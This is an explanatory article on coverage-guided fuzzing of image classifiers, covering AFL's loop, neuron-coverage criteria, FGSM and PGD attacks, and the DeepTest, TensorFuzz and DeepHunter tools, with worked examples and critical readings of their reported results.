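# Coverage-guided fuzzing of image classifiers with differentiable and non-differentiable transformations

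## How fuzzing is applied to an image classifier

A fuzzer is a tool that tests a program by running it repeatedly on randomly altered inputs and recording the inputs on which it fails. A coverage-guided fuzzer also measures which parts of the program each input reaches, and it makes its next inputs from those that reached new parts. Programmers first used fuzzing on ordinary software such as browsers and document readers. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also applied it to image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9.

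The classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training sets the weights from labelled examples. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a seven, so when the network misclassifies a seven as a one, there is no faulty line of code for a tester to find.

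### The fuzzing loop

The best-known coverage-guided fuzzer is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). It keeps a cheap record of the edges that an input takes through the program, an edge being a jump from one block of code to another. As the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes it, AFL keeps the inputs that discover new edges and throws the rest away. The documentation of its successor, AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, gives the loop in six steps:

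1. Load the user's starting files into a queue.
2. Take the next file, the seed, from the queue.
3. Try to trim the seed to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.
4. Mutate it many times: flip bits, add small integers, overwrite bytes, delete or duplicate blocks, splice two files together.
5. Run the program on each mutant, and add to the queue any mutant that caused a state transition not seen before.
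6. Go back to step 2.

The fuzzer saves mutants that crash the program with a fatal signal in a crashes folder, and those that make it exceed a time limit in a hangs folder.

Step 5 can greatly reduce the number of tries needed to find a bug. Suppose a program has a bug behind a check on the first four bytes of a file, and it compares those bytes one at a time. Blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average (256 to the fourth power). A fuzzer that keeps the file that passed the first comparison, then works on the second byte, needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly a thousand in all. The gain depends entirely on whether the feedback identifies real progress toward a bug, which is much less clear in a neural network.

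A fuzzer must also set the number of mutants it makes from each seed, usually called the seed's "energy". *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes that AFL computes energy from the seed's running time, its code coverage and the time at which the fuzzer generated it. One line of work reviewed in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* found that AFL spends most of its effort on paths that are easy to reach, and a variant called AFLFast found crashes faster by giving more mutations to seeds on rare paths.

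Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, carried the loop over to neural networks more or less part by part:

| Part of the loop | Ordinary program | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Thing under test | Compiled code | Trained network |
| Seed | A file | An image that the network labels correctly |
| Mutation | Bit flips, block deletion, splicing | Changes of brightness, noise, rotation and the like |
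| Feedback | New edges in the code | New states of the neurons |
| Failure | Crash or hang | A label different from the original image's |

Fuzzing an image classifier requires a different kind of mutation, because randomly changing bytes mostly produces files that the software rejects before the network runs, or pictures that mean nothing to a person. DeepHunter therefore uses eight image transformations, such as contrast changes and rotation.

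The feedback has to change because a typical classifier performs the same sequence of operations on every image, so almost any image executes all of its code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured this on fifteen networks, which ranged from digit readers with a few dozen neurons to general image classifiers with tens of thousands. In every network, ten randomly chosen inputs executed 100% of the code but activated at most 34% of the neurons, and at most 1.5% in the three largest networks. A fuzzer that tracked edge coverage would find nothing new after the first few images and would have no basis for choosing between mutants.

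MindSpore's *AI Model Security Testing Design*, the design page of a fuzzing module for a deep-learning framework, describes the most common form of the adapted loop. The tool picks a seed from the queue, applies a randomly chosen mutation several times to produce several variants, and runs the network on them. If the network labels a variant correctly, the tool measures coverage and adds the variant to the queue if it raises coverage. Misclassified variants are the output of the search and do not become seeds.

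### A failure without a crash

When a network misclassifies an image, it returns a label, often with high confidence, and the output looks like a correct one. There is no crash or error message to reveal the mistake. The fuzzer therefore needs a source of correct labels for the new images it generates, which are called mutants. Testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and an inexpensive one is hard to find for most interesting programs. Paying people to label every mutant would be impractical because the fuzzer generates thousands of them.

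Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round this for ordinary programs. For example, a program might find the shortest path between two points in a large road network. If it returns a path of length 34 from c to a, checking that no shorter path exists is very laborious. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest path from a to c must have the same length, so a tester can run that second query and compare the results without knowing the true answer to either. If the two lengths differ, the program has a bug. The method starts with runs that appear successful and uses a known relation between inputs to derive another test from each.

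For a classifier f, an image x and a transformation g, the relation is

f(g(x)) = f(x)

A slightly darkened or tilted "7" is still a "7", so mutants have the same label as their seed image without anyone having to label them. The seed comes from a labelled set, and the network has already classified it correctly. If the network labels a mutant differently from its seed, the test has failed.

Chen and colleagues point out that the reversed query in the road example is no use where roads are one-way, because the relation holds only under conditions that somebody has to know. With images, the conditions are vaguer. A "6" tilted by a few degrees is still a "6", but half a turn makes it a "9", and no theorem gives the angle at which the label stops being correct. A network that answers "9" to the turned image is right, but the fuzzer still records a failure. Xie and colleagues describe the resulting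 trade-off. Very small changes keep the meaning but seldom cause a misclassification, while large changes cause many misclassifications, more of which are meaningless. A mutant is valid if a person would still give it the original label, and every count of failed tests depends on which mutants are valid.

Pei and colleagues avoided the need for labels in a different way. They ran several networks trained for the same task and treated a disagreement between them as a sign that at least one was wrong. This method requires several networks and misses any error they all share.

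### Measuring which neurons an image reaches

A coverage criterion is a rule for counting how much of the network's internal behaviour a set of images has reached. Write N for the set of neurons and |N| for their number, T for the set of test images, and φ(x, n) for the output of neuron n on image x. This output is the neuron's activation. The oldest criterion, which Pei and colleagues introduced, calls a neuron activated if its output exceeds a threshold t. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one image activates:

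NC(T, t) = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", which contradicts the paper's own wording. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, a replication study by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), has "there exists".) The result depends heavily on t, and also on scaling. Where layers produce outputs of different sizes, Pei and colleagues first rescale each layer's outputs to run from 0 to 1, so that a neuron counts as active relative to the other neurons in its layer on that image.

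Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron's output exceeded a single threshold. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) defined finer criteria in *DeepGauge*, and DeepHunter later used them as feedback. These criteria are based on each neuron's lowest and highest outputs over the whole training set, low(n) and high(n). The range from low(n) to high(n) is the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it is the corner-case region, which by construction no training image reaches.

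*k-multisection coverage* cuts each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts the sections that some test image hits:

KMNC(T, k) = (sum over all n of the number of sections of n that T hits) / (k × |N|)

*Boundary coverage* counts excursions beyond either end. Let Upper be the set of neurons that some image in T drives above high(n), and Lower the set that some image drives below low(n). Then

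NBC(T) = (|Upper| + |Lower|) / (2 × |N|)

*Strong activation coverage* uses the upper end alone:

SNAC(T) = |Upper| / |N|

*Top-k coverage* looks at neurons in relation to their layer. For each image it takes the k neurons with the largest outputs in every layer, and it asks how many different neurons have ever been among them:

TKNC(T, k) = |{n in N : n is among the top k of its layer for some x in T}| / |N|

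A related count, top-k patterns, gives the number of different combinations of top neurons across all layers.

Take a made-up network of four neurons and two images, with t = 0.5 and k = 4:

| Neuron | low | high | Output on image 1 | Output on image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| n2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| n3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| n4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

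Only n1 and n3 exceed 0.5, so neuron coverage is 2/4, or 50%. For k-multisection coverage, the sections of n1 are 0.25 wide and those of the other three neurons are 0.2 wide. The two images hit the first and fourth sections of n1. Both hit the second section of n2, which counts once. Image 1 also hits the fourth section of n3, and image 2 hits the second section of n4. Together they cover 5 of the 16 sections, or 31.25%. Boundary coverage counts the two outputs that fall outside their neuron's range. Image 2 gives an output of 1.20 for n3, which is above the range, and image 1 gives 0.05 for n4, which is below it, so boundary coverage is 2/8, or 25%.

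Suppose image 1 is the seed and image 2 its mutant. The three coverage figures for image 1 alone are 1/4, 3/16 and 1/8. Adding image 2 raises all three, so a fuzzer would keep it under any of the criteria. Another mutant with outputs 0.85, 0.32, 0.95 and 0.40 would activate no new neuron, hit no new section and cross no boundary, so the fuzzer would drop it.

Ma and colleagues measured coverage in LeNet-4, a 148-neuron network that reads the handwritten digits of MNIST, a dataset of grey 28-by-28-pixel images. The 10,000 standard test images hit 70.4% of the sections at k = 1,000 but only 9.1% of the corner-case regions. Adding 10,000 images made by the JSMA attack raised corner-case coverage to 16.2%. The researchers take such rises as a sign that higher coverage goes with a better chance of finding defects. But the added images also doubled the size of the test set, and size alone can raise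 coverage. In k-multisection coverage, for example, 5,000 images can hit at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections.

### How far apart two images are

To limit a mutation, a tester needs a number for how much it has changed the image. Three distances are in common use, all computed from the pixel-by-pixel differences between the two images:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
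- L-infinity is the largest single difference.

The L0, L2 and L-infinity distances can give very different measures of the same change. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 10, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 280 and an L-infinity of 10. Turning one black pixel white gives an L0 of 1, while L2 and L-infinity are both 255. None of the three closely matches what people see. Moving a white digit on a black background one pixel to the left hardly changes how it looks, but it turns black pixels white and white pixels black along the edges of the strokes, so L-infinity is close to its maximum.

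### Following the gradient

A fuzzer tries changes to an image and checks the results, whereas a gradient-based attack calculates which change will increase the loss L(θ, x, y). Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for the image and y for the correct label. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. After training has adjusted the weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

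The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It runs the image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel and tells how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. It then throws away the sizes of the entries, keeps their signs, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction of its sign:

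x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Keeping only the sign of the gradient is the right choice if the limit is on the L-infinity norm. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about the sum of δᵢgᵢ over all pixels, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. Suppose all 784 gradient entries have size 0.01 and ε is 0.1. FGSM then raises the loss by about 0.78. Moving each pixel up or down by ε at random changes the loss by zero on average and typically by about 0.03 in either direction, some 28 times less than FGSM. This difference is the reason to use gradients, but it holds only where the loss is roughly linear around the image.

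Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that reliance on a single straight step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, run it as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point x₀ within distance ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xᵢ.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
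4. Project the result back into the permitted region: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵢ, y)))

The MNIST experiments used 40 steps of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues describe a looser version that adds a small random perturbation at every step and stops when the network misclassifies the image or time runs out.

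Adversarial training turns the attack into a remedy. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of the maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on the images it produces. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights on the altered batch. Yang and colleagues use a simpler form, in which they add the misclassified images, correctly labelled, to the original training set and train again.

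Adversarial training already had a large effect on small images in 2017. An MNIST network with ordinary training correctly classified 99.2% of clean test images and 6.4% of those altered by FGSM. A network adversarially trained with PGD scored 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% against FGSM and 89.3% against the strongest PGD attack that the researchers tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the gain was smaller and accuracy on clean images fell further, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network scored 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD.

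The attacks a network learns to resist depend on the images it is trained on. With a large ε, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images alone had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD images also protected against the other gradient attacks in their tests, and they conjecture that it protects against any attack that uses only the gradient. The conjecture applies to changes within ε of the original in L-infinity distance, and shifting a digit by one pixel usually far exceeds that limit.

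Random transformations and gradient attacks both produce misclassified images, but they may not expose the same weaknesses. If they do, a developer can retrain the network on PGD images, which are quick to make, and expect it to pass the fuzzing tests it failed before. If they don't, a network may withstand every gradient attack and still misclassify a tilted seven. One possible explanation for such a difference is that gradient attacks can use only differentiable transformations, while a fuzzer can also rotate or blur the image. Yang and colleagues set out to test this explanation.

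## DeepTest and TensorFuzz, the tools before DeepHunter

DeepTest and TensorFuzz came out shortly before DeepHunter and altered images differently. DeepTest, which Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built for self-driving cars, tilted, shifted, blurred or brightened whole photographs. TensorFuzz, which two Google researchers released in 2018, left the picture in place and added random noise to its pixels.

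### The steering models and the seven transformations

DeepTest evaluated three networks that take road photographs from a car's camera and return a steering angle rather than a class label. All three had placed well in a public competition held by Udacity, an online education company.

- Rambo (second place) merges the outputs of three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. They have 1,625, 3,801 and 13,473 neurons.
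- Chauffeur (third place) has a convolutional network of 1,427 neurons that extracts features from each frame. A recurrent network of 513 neurons then computes the angle from the features of the previous 100 frames.
- Epoch (sixth place) is a single convolutional network of 2,500 neurons. No trained copy was public, so Tian and colleagues trained their own. Its mean squared error was 0.10, against the 0.08 that its developers had reported.

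For the coverage experiments, the researchers chose seven simple transformations and gave each one ten settings:

| Transformation | What it does | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Adds a constant to every pixel value | 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Contrast | Multiplies every pixel value by a constant | 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbours | Ten settings of four standard filters |
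| Translation | Shifts the image along both axes | (10, 10) to (100, 100), in steps of 10 |
| Scaling | Enlarges the image | 1.5 to 6 times, in steps of 0.5 |
| Shear | Slants the image sideways | −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Rotation | Turns the image | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |

DeepTest's brightness settings only brighten and its scaling settings only enlarge, so these experiments include no darkened or shrunken road images. DeepTest also had fog and rain effects, which the researchers built from Photoshop filters.

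### When a changed steering angle counts as an error

A classifier's label either changes or stays the same, but a steering angle nearly always moves a little, and a car can safely tolerate small differences. DeepTest therefore needs a tolerance. Write h for the angle in the human label, s for the angle that the network returns for the altered image, and MSE for the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The network passes if

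(h − s)² ≤ λ × MSE

The tester chooses λ. Steering angles are scaled from −1 to 1, which represents 25 degrees in either direction. For Chauffeur, with an MSE of 0.06, a λ of 5 allows a squared difference of up to 0.30. This corresponds to a difference of 0.55, or about 14 degrees, so only a large steering mistake counts as an error.

The formula compares the new angle with the human label, not with the network's prediction for the original photograph. If that prediction was already poor, even a slight change to the photograph could produce an "error". Most violations probably did not arise this way, since the mean squared error was 0.41 on the violating images and 0.035 on their originals.

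Large changes cause another problem. If a photograph turns by 30 degrees, the correct steering angle may change too, and nobody can say by how much without looking at the picture. Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors only at settings where the network's average error stayed close to its average on the originals:

|MSE at this setting − MSE on the originals| ≤ ε

The filter removes settings that change the correct answer, but it also removes settings at which the network fails on most images, because both raise the average error. So a transformation with few reported errors may be one that the network handles well or one that it fails on almost every time.

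The number of errors falls sharply as λ increases. With ε at 0.03, the seven simple transformations gave 23,391 errors at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

### Which neurons each transformation reached

DeepTest used neuron coverage with an activation threshold of 0.2. Tian and colleagues first checked whether coverage correlated with steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 in Epoch, −0.10 in Chauffeur and −0.11 in Rambo. They took all three as support for using coverage as a guide because all were statistically significant. With enough images, even a very weak correlation is significant, so the results from Chauffeur and Rambo give little support.

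Next they applied all seven transformations, at all ten settings, to 1,000 photographs, which gave 70,000 mutants. To compare two transformations of the same photograph, they took the sets of neurons that each activated, A and B, and computed the Jaccard distance:

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 if both activate the same neurons and 1 if they have none in common. The medians ranged from 0.002, for Chauffeur's recurrent part, to 0.67. DeepTest reports seven medians for six networks, so it is unclear which value belongs to which of Rambo's parts. Different transformations therefore activated partly different neurons, except in the recurrent network.

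They also measured how many neurons each transformation added to those that the original photograph had activated. These are the median gains:

| Transformation | Chauffeur (convolutional part) | Epoch | Rambo, part 1 | Rambo, part 2 | Rambo, part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 134% | 193% | 14% | 3% | 89% |
| Shear | 113% | 398% | 10% | 30% | 167% |
| Translation | 99% | 155% | 29% | 38% | 263% |
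| Contrast | 80% | 179% | 10% | 23% | 18% |
| Brightness | 67% | 269% | 14% | 24% | 66% |
| Blur | 28% | 21% | 4% | 5% | 31% |
| Scaling | 0.67% | 93% | 0.41% | 1% | 4% |

In every column, the largest gain comes from a transformation that moves pixels, though not always the same one. Scaling also moves pixels, but it added almost nothing outside Epoch. The percentages make the gains look large because a single photograph activates few neurons. In Epoch, shear's 398% gain is 167 neurons added to about 42, in a network of 2,500.

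### The search over combinations

Since different transformations reach different neurons, stacking them might reach more. DeepTest searches for good stacks greedily:

1. Put the seed images on a stack and take the top one.
2. Pick one transformation from a queue of those that recently raised coverage, or at random if the queue is empty. Pick another at random, and choose random settings for both.
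3. Apply both to the image.
4. If the result raises coverage, save it as a test, put it on the stack and add both transformations to the queue.
5. After a fixed number of failures, go on to the next image.

Tian and colleagues ran the search from 100 photographs and compared it with 7,000 mutants of the same photographs, each with one transformation:

| Network | 100 photographs | 7,000 single-transformation mutants | Guided search | Gain over photographs | Gain over mutants |
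|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (convolutional part) | 46% | 75% | 88% | 90% | 17% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% | 104% | 22% |
| Rambo, part 1 | 44% | 57% | 64% | 47% | 12% |
| Rambo, part 2 | 30% | 58% | 70% | 134% | 21% |
| Rambo, part 3 | 97% | 97% | 98% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

The researchers summarise the gain over the 100 unaltered photographs as around 100%, but the plain average of the five gains is 75%. The search added between 0.5% and 22% over the single-transformation mutants.

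Even this smaller gain may not come from the guidance. Each guided image combines at least two transformations and the others use only one, so combining transformations could by itself explain the difference. Tian and colleagues don't report the comparison needed for a fair test, which is between the search and random combinations of transformations. The search did reach its coverage with far fewer saved images (254 for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo), but those counts exclude discarded attempts.

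### The errors, and how many were real

At λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors:

| Source of the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | – | 56 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | – | 43 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Shear | – | – | 23 | 23 |
| Rotation | – | 13 | – | 13 |
| Scaling | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
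| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |

Rambo's failures in fog make up about 65% of the total. The seven simple transformations account for 330 errors, or about 5%, and are the only ones that went through the ε filter. Tian and colleagues exempted fog and rain because neither should change the right answer, and guided images because each one mixes several transformations. The table therefore cannot be used to rank rotation against fog. It also cannot show that brightness exposes more faults than rotation or shear, because the filter removed an unknown number of large rotations and shears.

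The researchers checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 to be false positives, meaning that the network's angle was safe. The false positive rate was 2% overall, 8% for the simple transformations (27 of 330), 6% for the guided search, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. They call the check subjective and approximate. *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (Tian, 2021) gives settings for some of the examples. A shift of (40, 40) and a shear of 0.1 produced real errors, while a shift of (50, 50) and a shear of 0.4 produced false positives.

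The review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports a different objection to the fog and rain images, that such filters cannot imitate complex weather. *DeepRoad* (2018) replaced the filters with snow and rain scenes from a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. DeepRoad found thousands of inconsistent steering decisions in three Udacity models. According to another review, *Exiting the Simulation* (2022), DeepRoad's developers questioned whether the errors that earlier tools had found came from the driving system or from unrealistic pictures. This doubt applies most to fog and rain, which produced 82% of the errors DeepTest found.

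Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch on the original training data plus two thirds of the fog and rain images. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on the remaining fog images, from 0.13 to 0.07 on the remaining rain images, and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the unaltered photographs. They split the images at random, so the training and test sets probably contained near-identical frames from the same drive, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

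### TensorFuzz: noise and nearest neighbours

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) stayed closer to ordinary software fuzzers. It mutates images only by adding white noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount. The user sets the noise strength and can cap the L-infinity distance between a mutant and the original image it descends from. The tool then clips the pixel values to the range of the training images.

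TensorFuzz criticizes neuron coverage because it fills up too quickly. It cites an earlier finding that 25 random MNIST images activate close to 100% of the neurons in a digit classifier, which leaves a fuzzer almost no new coverage to find. Neuron coverage also treats each neuron separately, so it misses new combinations of active neurons.

TensorFuzz records the outputs of many neurons on an image as one list of numbers, the activation vector, and searches the vectors it has already stored for the nearest one. If the Euclidean distance between the two is greater than a threshold L, the image counts as new coverage and joins the corpus, TensorFuzz's version of the queue. For example, a layer of two neurons might have two stored vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with L = 0.5. A mutant that produces (1, 1) activates no new neuron, so neuron coverage does not rise, but TensorFuzz keeps it because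 its nearest neighbour is 1 away. A mutant that produces (0.9, 0.1) is only 0.14 from (1, 0), so TensorFuzz drops it.

If L is close to zero, almost every noisy image counts as new and the feedback is useless. If L is too large, the corpus stops growing. Users also have to find which neurons to record by trial and error. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by recording only the network's final scores or the layer just before them. To save time, the tool uses an approximate nearest-neighbour search, and it prefers to mutate recent additions to the corpus.

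TensorFuzz uses coverage only to choose which inputs to keep. The user supplies a separate function that defines what counts as a failure, so TensorFuzz can look for faults other than a wrong label. Both image experiments used small MNIST classifiers.

One TensorFuzz experiment searched for numerical errors. Computers represent an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero, as "not a number" (NaN), and a NaN can spread through later calculations. Odena and Goodfellow deliberately wrote a classifier's loss function badly so that NaNs could occur. The network still reached 98% accuracy, and no image in MNIST triggered a NaN. TensorFuzz found an input that did in each of ten runs, whereas random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Odena and Goodfellow add that a gradient method would have trouble here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number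 is to being a NaN. The experiment shows that TensorFuzz can find a planted fault, but it doesn't measure how common such faults are.

The other experiment tested quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to make it smaller and faster. The researchers cut a 32-bit classifier down to 16 bits, and both versions gave the same answers on all 10,000 test images. For 70% of the images it tried, TensorFuzz found a mutant on which the two versions disagreed, with the noise limited to an L-infinity distance of 0.4. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new disagreements. When the versions disagree about a mutant that still shows a recognisable digit, at least one of them is wrong. Odena and Goodfellow assume that nearly all images within the noise limit still show one.

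The published version by Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019), in *TensorFuzz*, went beyond planted faults and reports broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories.

### What each kind of mutation can reach

Neither group ran its tool on the other's networks, so their error counts can't be used to judge which tool is better. But each tool's mutations limited what it could find.

Suppose a digit classifier fails when a seven moves one pixel to the left. The shift changes some pixels by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so noise with an L-infinity limit of 0.4 can't produce it. Noise without the limit could, but the right pixels along the strokes would all have to change together. If there are 100 of them and each is equally likely to get brighter or darker, they all change in the right direction about once in 10³⁰ tries, and the changes must also be the right size. Coverage feedback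 offers little help, because it rewards unfamiliar activations whether or not the image looks like a shifted seven.

DeepTest produces the shift in one step, but it cannot produce fine pixel-level patterns. Each of its simple transformations has only a few parameters and applies the same rule across the whole picture, so none can brighten or darken each pixel independently, as noise does at random and FGSM does by calculation. If a network fails only on such patterns, DeepTest could run indefinitely and raise coverage without ever finding the failure.

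A fuzzer with both kinds of mutation can find both kinds of failure. Xie and colleagues gave DeepHunter eight transformations, which are DeepTest's seven simple ones plus noise.

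## DeepHunter and its two kinds of mutation

Xie and colleagues first described DeepHunter in a 2018 preprint, *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks*. They presented a revised paper in July 2019 at ISSTA, a software testing conference. Xie, Chen and colleagues followed it with a short tool paper, *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2019). All three papers use the same basic loop, but their experiments differ in length and in the rival methods they include, so their numbers can't be combined.

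### One round of fuzzing

DeepHunter begins with a profiling run. It passes the training images through the network and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron, which the finer coverage criteria need as a baseline. It then sorts the starting images, all of which the network labels correctly, into batches and puts the batches in a pool. A round of fuzzing goes like this:

1. Pick a batch from the pool, with a preference for batches that have had fewer turns.
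2. Sample some seeds from the batch.
3. Decide how many mutants to make from each seed. This step is the power schedule, the counterpart of AFL's "energy".
4. Mutate the seeds, and reject any mutant that has moved too far from its original.
5. Run the network on the mutants, and save those with a different label from their original as failed tests.
6. Measure the coverage of the remaining mutants. Return them to the pool if they reach something new, and drop them otherwise.

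Batching speeds up fuzzing. A graphics processor can often run a network on many images in little more time than it needs for one, so testing mutants one by one wastes much of the hardware. The preprint presents batching as the way to make fuzzing practical for larger networks. The tool paper describes the same loop for single seeds.

DeepHunter tracks coverage in an array of zeros and ones, with one entry for each neuron or section that the criterion counts. For LeNet-4, the array has 148 entries under neuron coverage and 148,000 under k-multisection coverage with k = 1,000. A mutant that turns even one 0 into a 1 counts as new coverage. The criterion determines how selective the fuzzer is, because a mutant has far more chances to hit one new section among 148,000 than to activate one new neuron among 148.

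DeepHunter puts failed tests in a folder called "crashes", as AFL does, and never returns them to the pool. Xie and colleagues suggest that developers keep the mutants that pass and raise coverage, and run them again after each update of the network to check whether the update has broken anything.

Because surviving mutants become seeds, DeepHunter can reach a failed test through many small mutations. The project's page *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results* shows a chain of mutants that starts from an MNIST "3". Over fourteen steps, dots gather around the digit until they form something like a dotted rectangle or a zero. The network then misclassifies the next mutant, after classifying every earlier image correctly. The page presents this as a sign of what coverage guidance can do, since a simple random mutation would hardly ever produce such a picture. That is fair for a single mutation,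 but a fuzzer that kept mutants at random could also build long chains, and one example can't show that the coverage check made this one possible.

### Which seeds get another turn

DeepTest and TensorFuzz both favour recent additions to their queues. The idea comes from ordinary fuzzing, where an input that has just reached a new branch of the code is a good starting point for reaching the branches next to it. DeepHunter's own strategy goes by how often a seed has already had a turn. With f(s) for the number of times the fuzzer has picked seed s, the chance of picking it again is

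P(s) = 1 − f(s)/γ, if f(s) < (1 − p_min) × γ

P(s) = p_min, otherwise

The tester sets both γ, which controls how quickly the chance falls, and p_min, a floor that lets old seeds still be picked. With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.1, a new seed has a P of 1, which falls to 0.75 after five turns, 0.5 after ten, and 0.1 from the eighteenth turn on. Several seeds can have a P of 1 at the same time, so the values are best read as relative chances.

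The tool has four strategies, including a uniform one, which picks each seed with equal probability, and two recency-based ones taken from DeepTest and TensorFuzz.

*FuzzInsight* (2026) points out a weakness in the frequency rule. DeepHunter counts turns for each mutant separately, regardless of which original image it descends from. Suppose the pool starts with two images, A and B, and each has had ten turns. Nine of A's mutants raised coverage and went back into the pool, and none of B's did. With the constants above, A and B each have a P of 0.5, and the nine new mutants each have a P of 1. The total is 10, so B has a 5% chance of the next turn and A's family has 95%. The rule is meant to spread the effort, but most of it goes to the descendants of one image. *FuzzInsight* calls this selection bias at the level of parent seeds. If B is a digit on which the network is fragile, the fuzzer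 may take a long time to reveal this.

### The two kinds of mutation

DeepHunter has eight transformations, and its developers sort them into two groups:

- **Pixel-value transformations** are changes of contrast, brightness, blur and noise. Each pixel stays where it is and gets a new value.
- **Affine transformations** are translation, scaling, shear and rotation. They move the content of the picture. A point at position (u, v) goes to (a·u + b·v + c, d·u + e·v + f), where the six constants depend on the transformation. A translation, for instance, changes only c and f.

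DeepHunter separates pixel-value transformations from affine ones to limit how much a chain of mutations can damage an image. A lineage, which is an original image and the successive mutants derived from it, may contain any number of pixel-value transformations but at most one affine transformation. For their later replication, Yang and colleagues grouped the transformations differently, moving blur to the other group, and based the variants DH-D and DH-N on that grouping.

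Xie and colleagues justify the limit by their experience that repeated affine transformations often produced invalid results. Nine rotations of 20 degrees, each harmless by itself, add up to a half turn, which makes a "6" into a "9", and repeated shifts can push a digit out of the frame.

Because of this limit, DeepHunter can't both shift and tilt an image. It will therefore pass a classifier that handles shifted digits and tilted digits but fails on digits that are both. DeepTest's guided search could combine such transformations.

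### How far a mutant may go

Pixel-value transformations have no limit on their number, so DeepHunter limits their total effect instead. Write r for a reference image, m for the mutant and "size" for the number of pixel values in the image. On a scale from 0 to 255, DeepHunter accepts the mutant under these conditions:

- If L0(r, m) < α × size, the changed pixels may take any value.
- Otherwise, L-infinity(r, m) must be below β × 255.

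DeepHunter allows a mutation to change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A few bright specks or a slight change in the light don't hide what a photograph shows. DeepHunter rejects a large change to a large part of the image because it might hide what the image shows.

The preprint gives no values for α and β. MindSpore (2019) sets them to 0.02 and 0.2 in its later implementation of DeepHunter. For an MNIST image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, 2% is 15.68, so up to 15 pixels may change by any amount. If 16 or more change, each must change by less than 51 levels.

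Letting even 15 pixels change freely isn't always safe on an image this small, because the condition limits their number but not their position. Fifteen white pixels scattered over the background look like dirt, but fifteen in a row might close the gap in a "5" and make it resemble a "6".

#### Why there is a reference image

If a lineage has no affine step, the reference is the original image. After an affine step, the reference is the original image with that step applied. Without this adjustment, the condition would reject nearly every rotation, because a slight tilt, like a shift, changes pixels all along the edges of the strokes, easily more than 15 of them and by up to 255 levels.

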